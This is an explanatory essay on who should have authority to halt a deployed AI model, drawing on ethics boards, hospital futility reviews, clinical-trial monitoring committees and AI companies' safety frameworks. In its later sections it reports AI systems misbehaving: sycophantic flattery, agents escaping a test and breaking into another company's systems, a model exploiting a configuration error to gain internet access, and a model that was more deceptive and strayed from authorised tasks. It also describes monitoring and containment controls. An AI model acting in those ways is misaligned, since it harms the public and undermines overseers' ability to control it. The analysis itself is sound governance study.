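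In 2023, this was the only AI ethics board that Schuett and colleagues found that could make binding decisions. An external board gets this power through a contract. A company that defies the board may be liable for breach of contract, but the board cannot physically force it to comply. An advisory board relies on persuasion, publicity and the threat of resignation. In 2022, nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-carrying drones in schools without consulting them first.

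The boards' resources also varied widely. Meta's had 22 members and about $20 million a year, committed several years ahead. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting, and held two official meetings annually. A board that meets twice a year can review a company's policy on halts, but it can't decide on a halt at short notice. Even Meta's board normally required eight weeks' notice for an in-person meeting and two days for a remote one, though it could move faster in an imminent emergency.

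Axon replaced its board with a council that comments on a limited number of products. Meta's Oversight Board has survived, but its binding power does not extend to the company's general policies. When Meta loosened its content rules in January 2025, the board could only criticise the change afterwards, and in April it called the announcement hasty. In 2024, OpenAI instead gave a committee of its own board of directors authority to delay releases over safety concerns. Directors have legal powers over a company that outside advisers lack, but they also have duties to the company whose model they are judging. Their authority to delay a release does not automatically include authority to halt a model that customers already use.

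### Adapting the procedure to a model with millions of users

No AI company or government is known to have used the 2015 procedure to decide whether to halt a model. Some of its steps fit the waterworks example much better than others.

| Step | Possible counterpart for an AI model | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation | Engineers, evaluators and major customers look for a narrower restriction | Good |
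| Notice | The decider warns customers and those responsible for people at risk | Good, if the warning does not help attackers |
| Second opinion | Another evaluator repeats the test | Good, if it has full access to the model |
| Committee review | A panel with no stake in the model's revenue hears both sides | Good for lasting restrictions, too slow for emergencies |
| Transfer | Users move to another model | Depends on the other model's dangers |
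| Outside appeal | A court or independent panel reviews the halt | Better after a suspension than before it |
| Carrying out the decision | The developer cuts access and helps those who depend on the model | Good |

A hospital committee and a developer's committee are likely to err in opposite directions. In a futility dispute, the hospital usually wants to stop treatment and the family wants to continue, so a committee that favours its hospital will stop treatment too soon. A developer earns money while its model runs, so a committee that favours the developer will halt the model too late. Legal immunity would also work differently for a developer. Protecting it from customers' lawsuits when it halts a model in good faith would remove one reason to delay, but protecting it from liability because its own committee had approved continued use would weaken its reason to halt.

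Texas hospitals have to continue life support during the review because death is irreversible. With a dangerous model, the irreversible harm may come from leaving it running. If the authority in the waterworks example followed the Texas timetable and left the add-on running, the waterworks would remain exposed for at least 32 days. It makes more sense to block the add-on first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. The authority should not need the high certainty that doctors need before they refuse treatment in an emergency, because waiting may cause irreversible harm and a short suspension does less harm than a withdrawal.

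In place of the family, a hearing on halting a model needs representatives for at least two groups, those who would lose the service and those whom the model endangers. Large customers can send a lawyer, but people who drink water from the threatened waterworks may never have heard of the model, so the waterworks' operator or a public health agency would have to speak for them. A surrogate can consent to treatment for one patient, but none of these representatives could consent to danger on everyone's behalf. They could only tell the decider about losses it might otherwise miss.

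To give a second opinion, another institute should run the attack itself with its own methods, because reading the first institute's report would not reveal a badly designed test. Unlike a doctor giving a second opinion, it should let the authority decide whether to halt the model. The authority should not wait for the two institutes to agree completely. If the first institute succeeded in 6 of 20 attempts and the second in 2 of 20, both have still shown that the attack works.

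Transferring a patient to another hospital is the hardest step to adapt to AI models. Moving users to another model reduces the damage from a halt, provided that the other model cannot carry out the same attack. If it can, the attacker may move too. Moving the dangerous model to a company willing to host it would defeat the halt. A hospital's willingness to accept a patient is some evidence that the treatment is defensible, and the patient bears most of the consequences, whereas a rival company may be willing to host a dangerous model only because it expects to profit while other people bear the risk. The English approach is the better guide, since the judge in Charlie Gard's case did not treat a willing provider as a sufficient reason to continue treatment.

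A standing committee could still help after an emergency suspension, when the parties have time to negotiate. The call centres might accept a version of the add-on that cannot connect to outside networks, and the waterworks' operator might agree once the institute had tested it. If the two sides could not agree, the committee would tell the authority what each had refused and why.

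## How clinical trials separate monitoring from stopping

In a clinical trial, the first sign of harm may be a small difference in deaths between two groups of several thousand people, which no doctor treating individual patients could notice. Many large trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, an independent group that reviews the results as they accumulate and recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The trial's sponsor, usually a drug company or a public research body, then decides.

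### From charter to recommendation

The main American guidance on data monitoring committees is the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026). The idea for these committees goes back to 1967, when advisers to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) argued that someone had to watch a trial's results to protect participants, but that people closely involved in the trial could not be fully objective about the results. American regulations require a committee only for some emergency research in which patients cannot consent, but the FDA strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness.

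Before the trial starts, the sponsor and the committee agree on a written charter. The charter lists the questions the committee will address, the recommendations it may make, when it will meet and what data it will see. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI) recommends that they settle the charter before the first patient enrols. If members chose their rules after seeing the results, critics could suspect them of tailoring the rules to those results.

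The sponsor usually appoints the members, who include doctors from the relevant speciality and at least one statistician. They receive a fee but should have no other financial ties to the sponsor or its direct competitors, and no other role in the trial. The FDA also advises against appointing people with strong views on the treatment's merits. But it warns that defining independence too strictly would exclude the most knowledgeable researchers, who have often worked with companies in their field.

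Most large drug trials are blinded, meaning that patients and their doctors do not know who is receiving which treatment. A statistician independent of the sponsor prepares the interim results, and normally only this statistician and the trial's monitoring committee compare the groups, in a closed session. The sponsor, the investigators and sometimes FDA staff can join them in an open session to discuss matters that do not reveal the comparison, such as how quickly patients are enrolling.

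After most meetings the committee recommends continuing as planned, and its report may be one sentence long. It can also recommend stopping the trial, suspending enrolment until it has resolved a doubt, lowering the dose, or warning participants of a new danger. When it recommends a change, it gives the sponsor only the data needed to decide, so that the rest stays secret if the trial goes on. In some trials the recommendation goes first to a steering committee, which may include investigators, outside experts and representatives of the sponsor.

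The committee's recommendation involves a value judgement. Members weigh evidence of benefit and harm, and may advise stopping when they think the benefits are unlikely to outweigh the risks. An AI evaluator's role is closer to that of the independent statistician, who makes no recommendation.

### Why the sponsor decides without seeing the data

A sponsor that knew the interim results could damage the trial even while acting in good faith. If it learned halfway through that its drug was helping women but not men, it might enrol more women or change the main measure of success, and the trial would no longer be a fair test. A sponsor that hasn't seen the results can still change the trial in response to outside news without anyone suspecting that the results prompted the change. It also has less reason to put pressure on the committee.

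The FDA nevertheless leaves the final decision to the sponsor, which is legally responsible for monitoring the trial. This is also practical, because a committee often follows a single trial, while the sponsor may be running several with the same drug and has the staff to notify hospitals and regulators. The weakness is that a sponsor can reject advice to stop.

### Repeated looks at the data

Suppose a drug has no effect, and statisticians test for a difference at the usual 5 per cent level. If they test five times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant difference, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5 to about 14 per cent. This is lower than the chance of at least one false alarm in five separate experiments, which is about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95^5), because each test in the trial includes the data from earlier ones.

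Early looks at trial data need stricter limits for stopping. Statisticians state each limit as a P value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment has no effect. Under the Haybittle-Peto rule, a committee recommends stopping early only if P is below 0.001, which leaves the limit for the final test almost unchanged. The rule Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979 is extremely strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate.

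| Look | Same limit each time | Haybittle-Peto | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.05 | about 0.05 | 0.041 |
| Overall chance of a false alarm | 14% | about 5% | 5% |

The O'Brien-Fleming rule makes it almost impossible to stop a trial at the first interim analysis, when a few patients who do well by chance can make a useless drug seem effective.

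These limits are for concluding that a treatment works. Committees often use looser limits for harm because, as the FDA explains, stopping a trial for harm usually requires less proof than stopping it for benefit. But looser limits produce more false alarms, and the FDA says a committee may want firmer evidence of harm when a drug seems to be achieving its main purpose but may have a serious side effect. The committee may then need a precise estimate of the side effect before it can weigh it against the benefit.

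### Statistical futility

In a trial, "futility" means the study is very unlikely to show a benefit even if it runs to the end. The committee may then recommend stopping, to spare participants a treatment that probably does not work and to save money.

This judgement depends on what the committee assumes about future results. Suppose a trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the benefit its designers hoped for, but halfway through, the two groups have done equally well. If the drug does nothing, the trial has about a 0.3 per cent chance of ending with a significant benefit. If the drug is as good as the designers hoped and has had bad luck so far, the chance is about 32 per cent. The committee has to choose one of these assumptions, or something in between, and decide how low a chance is too low to continue. Doctors who call a treatment futile because it rarely works face a similar choice.

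For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is a series of tests in which the remaining results can no longer change the decision. If an authority has agreed to act on four successful attacks in 40 attempts, evaluators can report as soon as the fourth attack succeeds.

### The torcetrapib trial

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, or "good", cholesterol. The drug's largest trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. According to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010), 7,533 of them took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo. The researchers planned to follow them for an average of 4.5 years.

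An independent committee reviewed the major events in Pfizer's torcetrapib trial every month, according to The Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) reports that, about a month before the trial ended, the committee told Pfizer there was no reason to stop. On 1 December 2006, the committee counted 82 deaths among people taking torcetrapib and 51 among those not taking it.

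A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence was. If torcetrapib had no effect on survival, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group. The torcetrapib group would then be expected to have 66.5 deaths, with a standard deviation of √133 / 2, or about 5.8. The 82 deaths in that group were 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which gives a P value of about 0.007. An equally large difference in the drug's favour would not have met the Haybittle-Peto limit of 0.001, but a committee can reasonably act on weaker evidence when the drug appears harmful.

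*End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer* (Berenson, 2006) reports that the monitors called Pfizer on Friday evening to recommend stopping the trial. The company's chief scientist heard at seven on Saturday morning. Senior executives were discussing the results by eight and decided to stop the trial less than three hours later. Pfizer began notifying about 100 hospitals and clinics that afternoon, and shortly after nine in the evening it announced that it was abandoning the drug, in which it had invested nearly $1 billion. Pfizer's announcement (2006) dates the monitors' message to Saturday, but on either account the company acted within about a day.

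On the Thursday, Pfizer's chief executive had told investors that torcetrapib could be among the most important developments for heart disease in decades. He could say this in good faith because nobody at the company had seen the comparison. Leaving the decision to Pfizer also helped because the committee was monitoring only ILLUMINATE, while the company stopped every torcetrapib trial at once.

*Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reported in its final analysis that the risk of death was 58 per cent higher with torcetrapib (95 per cent confidence interval 14 to 119 per cent). But the drug had raised good cholesterol by 72 per cent and lowered bad cholesterol by 25 per cent, so anyone monitoring only cholesterol would have thought the trial was going well.

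One famous case cannot show how often sponsors accept advice to stop. Pfizer also had an easier decision than many AI developers would, because torcetrapib was not yet on sale and no customers depended on it. According to Berenson, the monitors had concluded that the results could not come to favour the drug, so continuing the trial offered Pfizer little hope of recovering its investment.

### When a sponsor overrules its committee

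A sponsor can also stop a trial that its monitoring committee wants to continue. In 2002, British researchers were running WISDOM, a trial of long-term hormone replacement therapy. That summer, American researchers stopped part of a much larger study, the Women's Health Initiative. They had found that oestrogen combined with progestogen increased the risk of breast cancer, heart disease and stroke, though it reduced hip fractures and bowel cancer.

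The WISDOM investigators argued for continuing the trial, with the support of their steering committee and data monitoring committee. The UK Medical Research Council considered their case alongside the American results and closed the trial in October, according to *The Women's international study of long-duration oestrogen after menopause (WISDOM)*. Important members of the team found other jobs before they could analyse the data, which long delayed the main findings.

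The committee and the council could reasonably have reached different conclusions, because a committee can be right that its own trial is going acceptably, while a funder has to ask whether the trial is still worth running after another study has reported. Overruling advice to stop may leave participants exposed to a dangerous treatment, but overruling advice to continue does not. An AI company or authority could therefore be allowed to halt a model without its monitors' agreement, but required to publish its reasons whenever it rejected their advice to halt.

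### Testing a deployed model again and again

O'Brien and colleagues drew an early comparison between trials and deployed AI models in a footnote about the paused Covid-19 trials. A trial could pause if either the company or the safety board found a participant's illness concerning. AstraZeneca then needed approval from regulators in Brazil, India, Japan, South Africa and the UK to resume one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged this process could be cumbersome, but thought pausing an AI model might sometimes have far smaller drawbacks and far greater benefits. They did not recommend how to divide the authority to halt a model.

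They did recommend testing deployed models regularly, which makes the problem of repeated looks worse than it is in a trial. Each round of tests uses fresh attempts, so false alarms accumulate faster.

Suppose a developer has accepted that its model succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts at a certain attack. Every month, evaluators make 100 new attempts to check whether the rate has risen. The table compares three rules for raising an alarm, including how likely each is to detect an update that raises the rate to 6 per cent.

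| Rule for raising an alarm | False alarm in one month | At least one false alarm in a year | Detects a rise to 6% in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more successes | 5.1% | 47% | 72% |
| 7 or more successes | 0.4% | 5% | 39% |
| 5 or more, then 5 or more again in an immediate repeat | 0.3% | 3% | 52% |

With the first rule, the developer has almost an even chance of a false alarm within a year. If it tested for ten such dangers every month, a false alarm would be almost certain. The second rule solves this problem but misses most real increases in the first month. The third rule produces fewer false alarms than the second and detects more real increases, but it occasionally requires an extra round of tests.

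Evaluators can repeat a test to check its result, but a trial committee that has seen 133 deaths cannot repeat the trial. However, the figures assume that the attempts are independent and that only chance causes errors. Repeating a test would not correct errors caused by its design.

The developer can act before the repeat test is done. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a low threshold for mild responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutting the model down. They warn that staff who receive too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. In the example, the developer could tighten its filter after the first alarm and suspend the affected feature if the repeat test confirmed it.

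### What a deployed model lacks

The torcetrapib committee could attribute the extra deaths to the drug because the trial's control group showed how many people died without taking it. As Medical Xpress points out, doctors would at first have prescribed torcetrapib to the patients at highest risk, whose heart attacks would not have seemed unusual. Without a trial, the drug might have killed hundreds or thousands of people before anyone noticed.

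Developers usually have no control group once a model is in use. If attacks on waterworks double after a release, the model may be responsible, but the attackers may also be using a rival model or have found a new flaw themselves. A developer could give an update to a random half of its customers first and compare the two halves. The comparison might reveal a common problem, such as more harmful requests getting past the filter, but it would probably miss a rare catastrophe. It could also miss attacks whose victims are not customers.

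A drug company that learns of a trend halfway through a trial can spoil the blinded comparison. Evaluators of a deployed AI model have no such comparison to protect, so they also have less reason to keep the results from the developer, which can repair a safeguard once it learns how an attack works. The evaluators should still be independent, and they may need to keep some test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them.

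A trial also has a planned end, so statisticians can divide a fixed allowance of false alarms among a known number of interim analyses. A deployed model may stay in service indefinitely, and if testing never stops, any fixed limit that results can exceed by chance will eventually produce a false alarm. The developer could instead set an allowance for each year or each version. But if the model gains new tools between tests, the earlier results come from a different system, and evaluators cannot simply combine them with the new ones.

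Researchers running a trial agree in advance on what counts as harm. In the Women's Health Initiative, they used an index that combined several diseases to weigh hip fractures against breast cancers. According to *Experiences of a long-term randomized controlled prevention trial in a maiden environment*, the monitoring board advised in 2000 and 2001 that participants should be told the hormones being tested were unlikely to protect their hearts, but it favoured continuing the trial because the overall balance of harm and benefit was uncertain. The researchers stopped the trial in 2002, when the breast cancer results crossed a preset limit and the index showed more harm than benefit.

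A harm can also matter more when the expected benefit fails to appear. *Impact of Cyclooxygenase Inhibitors in the Women's Health Initiative Hormone Trials* reports that the NIH stopped a companion trial of oestrogen alone because the treatment increased strokes without protecting the heart. *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial* reports a 35 per cent increase in strokes, a risk that some women might have accepted from a drug that prevented many heart attacks. For AI models, nobody has agreed on an index for weighing a small chance of a biological attack against interrupted emergency calls.

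AI evaluators could more easily borrow the way trials handle doubtful cases. The FDA describes separate committees that decide whether an event counts as, for example, a heart attack, without knowing which treatment the patient received. Graders in the waterworks tests could likewise decide whether obtaining an unused password counts as a success without knowing whether the old or new version of the model obtained it.

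The FDA may ask for the monitoring committee's charter before a trial and for its minutes and data afterwards, and sponsors must notify the agency promptly if they stop a trial because of safety concerns. A sponsor that ignored advice to stop would therefore leave written evidence for the regulator to find. When a developer tests its own model, outsiders usually see only what the company publishes, so they may never learn that it dismissed an alarm or changed a limit after seeing the results. An advisory committee then has little influence over a company determined to keep its model running, which is one reason some people want AI evaluators to have the power to stop a model themselves.

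## Leaving the decision to the developer

The company that built a frontier model usually decides whether to halt it. Governments occasionally step in, but in most cases the company needs no outside approval to keep a model running. Several companies have published their procedures for such decisions. OpenAI's decisions since 2025 to roll back one model and hold back others give some evidence of how a developer uses this power.

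### The developer's advantages

The developer knows its model better than any outsider. If someone reports a new way around the safeguards, its engineers can search their records for other users who have tried it, repeat the attack with the safeguards off, and check whether an earlier version has the same fault. A regulator would have to request each step and might not know which to request.

The developer can also act quickly. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes new rules for training and testing OpenAI's more capable models when they use tools. Automated monitors look for signs such as data theft or attempts to get round safeguards. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. By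 November, OpenAI could cut off its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. Engineers built this control into the systems that run the models, so it works even if a research team doesn't have its own off switch.

These controls apply to research rather than to the service that customers use, but a company that hosts its own model could build similar ones for customers. The 30-minute rule also means that an activity stops when staff are unsure. These precautions interrupt research and add about 20 per cent to the computing needed for whatever OpenAI monitors.

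Because the developer runs the accounts, filters and tools, it can often block one feature or one group of customers without affecting the rest. Officials who do not know how the service works may order a restriction that the company can carry out only by cutting off every customer, as happened in the June 2026 suspension.

A developer needs less evidence than an authority does to halt a model. If its contracts allow, it can suspend its own product on a suspicion and apologise if the suspicion was wrong. An authority may have to defend its order in court, so it will tend to wait for stronger evidence.

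These are strong reasons for developers to keep the power to halt their own models, but much weaker reasons to deny that power to everyone else, because they depend on the developer wanting to halt. The difficult case is a developer that knows its model well and could stop it within a minute, but prefers to keep it running.

### Who decides under the companies' frameworks

Anthropic published the first framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models in September 2023. GovAI, a research institute, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. The table compares three of these frameworks, using the 2025 text of Google DeepMind's.

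| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Company experts | Company staff, with outside testers for some models | Company staff, with outside testers for some models |
| Who advises | Internal critics and usually some outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | Internal safety specialists |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | A corporate governance body |
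| Who can overrule | Nobody named, though the board and a trust must approve some decisions | A committee of the board | Nobody named |
| Model already running | Regular risk reports | Review if safeguards fail or conditions change | Updates to the safety argument |

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts assess its models and draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who carries out and interprets the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.

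The reports cover every model that Anthropic offers to the public and must explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the company has to reconsider its deployed models at least twice a year. Between reports, the policy requires extra analyses only when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. A newly discovered bypass in an older public model does not require one. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing deployment to make its models safer, but the policy does not specify what evidence would lead to a pause or how the company would carry it out.

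Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group's members for one year at a time, makes all final decisions, and can act without waiting for the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse those decisions.

OpenAI's framework can apply to a running model in two situations. OpenAI must assess the model again if it changes the conditions of use so much that the old assessment no longer fits, for example by letting customers retrain the model. It must also review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working. Under a fast track for sudden dangers, the group's chair and the chief executive coordinate an immediate response. But the framework does not specify what happens to the model if the review goes badly.

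The group is supposed to recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. This makes sense when a narrow restriction would work, but it is risky when nobody yet knows how far a fault extends. The 2025 revision also gave less priority to safety drills, in which staff rehearse an emergency, and more to continuous testing of safeguards. Drills can reveal problems that such testing would miss, such as a night shift on which nobody knows who may switch the model off.

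OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and European law, comes closer to a rule for deployed models. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting them might no longer hold. For models subject to the EU's AI Act, it must reassess the risks and update its report if something has seriously undermined those reasons. The recorded conditions are almost triggers for a halt, but the framework does not name anyone who must withdraw the model when one occurs. Response teams can act to contain an incident, which could include halting the model.

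OpenAI's two documents also define serious harm differently. The legal one covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* concerns death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Google DeepMind's framework bars the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level until a corporate governance body accepts a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. Staff update the safety case after release as they learn about new attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) added explicit decisions about whether a model's risks are acceptable, and in April 2026 the company added another set of capability levels to track. The 2025 text does not specify what happens to a deployed model if its safety case stops being convincing.

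All three companies provide for some review after release, but none of these documents contains a procedure for taking a model out of service that specifies what triggers the withdrawal, who decides, and when the model can return. Perez found similar gaps in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or when operation could resume.

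Some other developers more explicitly identify a halt as an option. Nvidia's 2025 framework mentions rolling a model back or ending its availability if significant misuse risks emerge in production. xAI's 2025 framework mentions shutting a system down temporarily if leaving it on would unjustifiably raise the likelihood of a catastrophe. Both frameworks leave the company to judge when the danger is great enough.

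That discretion is common. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks they scored used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that adopted the best practices in the group would have scored 75 per cent. Most companies could therefore make their procedures much clearer by adopting practices their competitors already use.

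### What OpenAI has stopped

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It relied on the favourable results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

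By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

The testers' unease was weak evidence of what was wrong, but a few more days of testing would have done little harm. OpenAI instead treated the lack of a measured fault as a sign that none existed. It has since committed to blocking releases over such doubts, even when the metrics look good.

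The rollback is good evidence of how fast a developer can act. OpenAI first used a quick partial measure, and it had a sound earlier version to restore. But users were complaining publicly about the flattery, so the company also had a commercial reason to remove it. A developer may not have that reason to withdraw a model that helps a few people attack waterworks, because its customers may still be satisfied. The *Preparedness Framework* was also not designed for a fault like flattery. OpenAI had revised it ten days before the update and moved the risks of persuasion to its other policies.

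OpenAI's next major decisions concerned Astra, a model it had not yet released. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the higher of its framework's two levels. In cybersecurity, that level includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The company had reached its conclusion only the night before.

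OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra until they met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. It also suspended reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes this caution partly to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

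OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model met the Critical threshold. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI had to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the rewrite was still under way in August. OpenAI was therefore deciding what would make it safe to continue while development of its own new model was on hold. Clinical researchers avoid this position by settling a trial's charter before the first patient enrols. The new safeguards may be strict, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have demanded more if it had less to lose.

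In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model had helped to develop working attacks on 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. That ability would be useful to attackers, but also to the people who maintain Linux, to whom OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings with proposed fixes. By limiting access to the model, OpenAI could still keep some of the benefit.

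OpenAI also stopped work twice in September. IT之家 reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision as an example of how the company slows releases when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

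Only the GPT-4o rollback halted a model that the public was using. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra before its release, and the 11-day stop affected training and testing. The summer's measures mostly interrupted training and tests, but after the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI also stopped running frontier models in its research systems on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. If staff were relying on those models for everyday work, this was a halt of internal use.

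These decisions show that a developer will accept delay and expense for safety, but not that it would choose on its own to withdraw a popular model from paying customers because the model was too dangerous.

### Commercial pressure and competition

In the earlier calculation, a developer that counted only its own losses would wait for a 17 per cent chance of serious harm before halting, while the public would want it to act at 1 per cent. Customers also press developers to keep models available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many complained. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o for safety reasons, but a company that withdrew a popular model for those reasons could expect similar complaints.

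Competition can lead even a public-spirited company to keep a dangerous model running. Suppose a company counts everyone's losses and, as before, serious harm (*L*) would be 99 times as bad as a needless halt (*C*), which puts its threshold at 1 per cent. Now suppose that a rival offers a similar model, and that 90 per cent of the harm would happen anyway because attackers would switch to it. The halt would prevent only a tenth of the harm, so *L* falls to 9.9*C* and the threshold rises to

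*C* / (*C* + 9.9*C*) ≈ 9.2%

At a probability of 5 per cent, the company leaves its model on, and its rival does the same calculation and reaches the same decision. If both halted, they would prevent all the harm at twice the cost, and the threshold would be 2*C* / (2*C* + 99*C*), or about 2 per cent. Because 5 per cent is above that threshold, the companies should halt together, even though neither has enough reason to halt alone.

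Anthropic gave much the same reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026. Earlier versions committed it to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It commits to delaying its most capable models in only two situations. One is when it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The other is when all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. It remains free to pause in other circumstances.

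GovAI thinks that, on balance, a company should be honest about its constraints rather than retain commitments it will not follow. That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but it also strengthens the argument against leaving each developer to decide alone. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

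Companies can also overuse the argument about rivals. Attackers may not find an equally useful model, or may lose weeks adapting to one. A rival may also halt its own model once it learns of the danger, especially if both models share the fault. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in response to a rival's dangerous release only if it rigorously confirms the release, judges that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit how far competition can weaken safeguards, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

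Axios reported in November 2026 that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

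OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. Anthropic is right about internal models, because a model that writes a company's code and runs its experiments can do damage even if no customer ever uses it. But neither company named a result that would make it stop using a model. A news report based on insiders' accounts cannot show how many employees share these fears. It does show that people who know a model well can disagree about whether to use it, so someone still has to decide whose judgement prevails.

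### Checks inside the company

One remedy is to let the board overrule the chief executive. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally has this power, but can use it only if it hears about a danger in time. OpenAI writes only that its safety decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. A board may also be unable to enforce its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the company had agreed to take him back and replace most of the directors who had removed him. A board that ordered an unpopular halt might face the same resistance, although the 2023 dispute was not about halting a model.

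Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is further from the company's commercial interests. Its main power is to choose a majority of the directors, so it could eventually replace a board that ignored a danger, but this would take far too long for an urgent halt. According to Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The Trust and the board must also both approve a risk report when the danger from competitors' models is a major reason for going ahead. This is a useful check because the people most tempted by that reason cannot act on it alone. However, according to Anthropic's 2023 description of the Trust, a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

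Timing limits the Trust's influence over other decisions. A trial's monitoring committee gives its advice before the sponsor decides, but at Anthropic the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally decide first and inform the Trust afterwards. Any outside reviewers get the report within a week of the Trust receiving it and have 30 days to comment. Their criticism may come too late to affect the decision they are reviewing, though it can improve the next one. The company says it will try to complete outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

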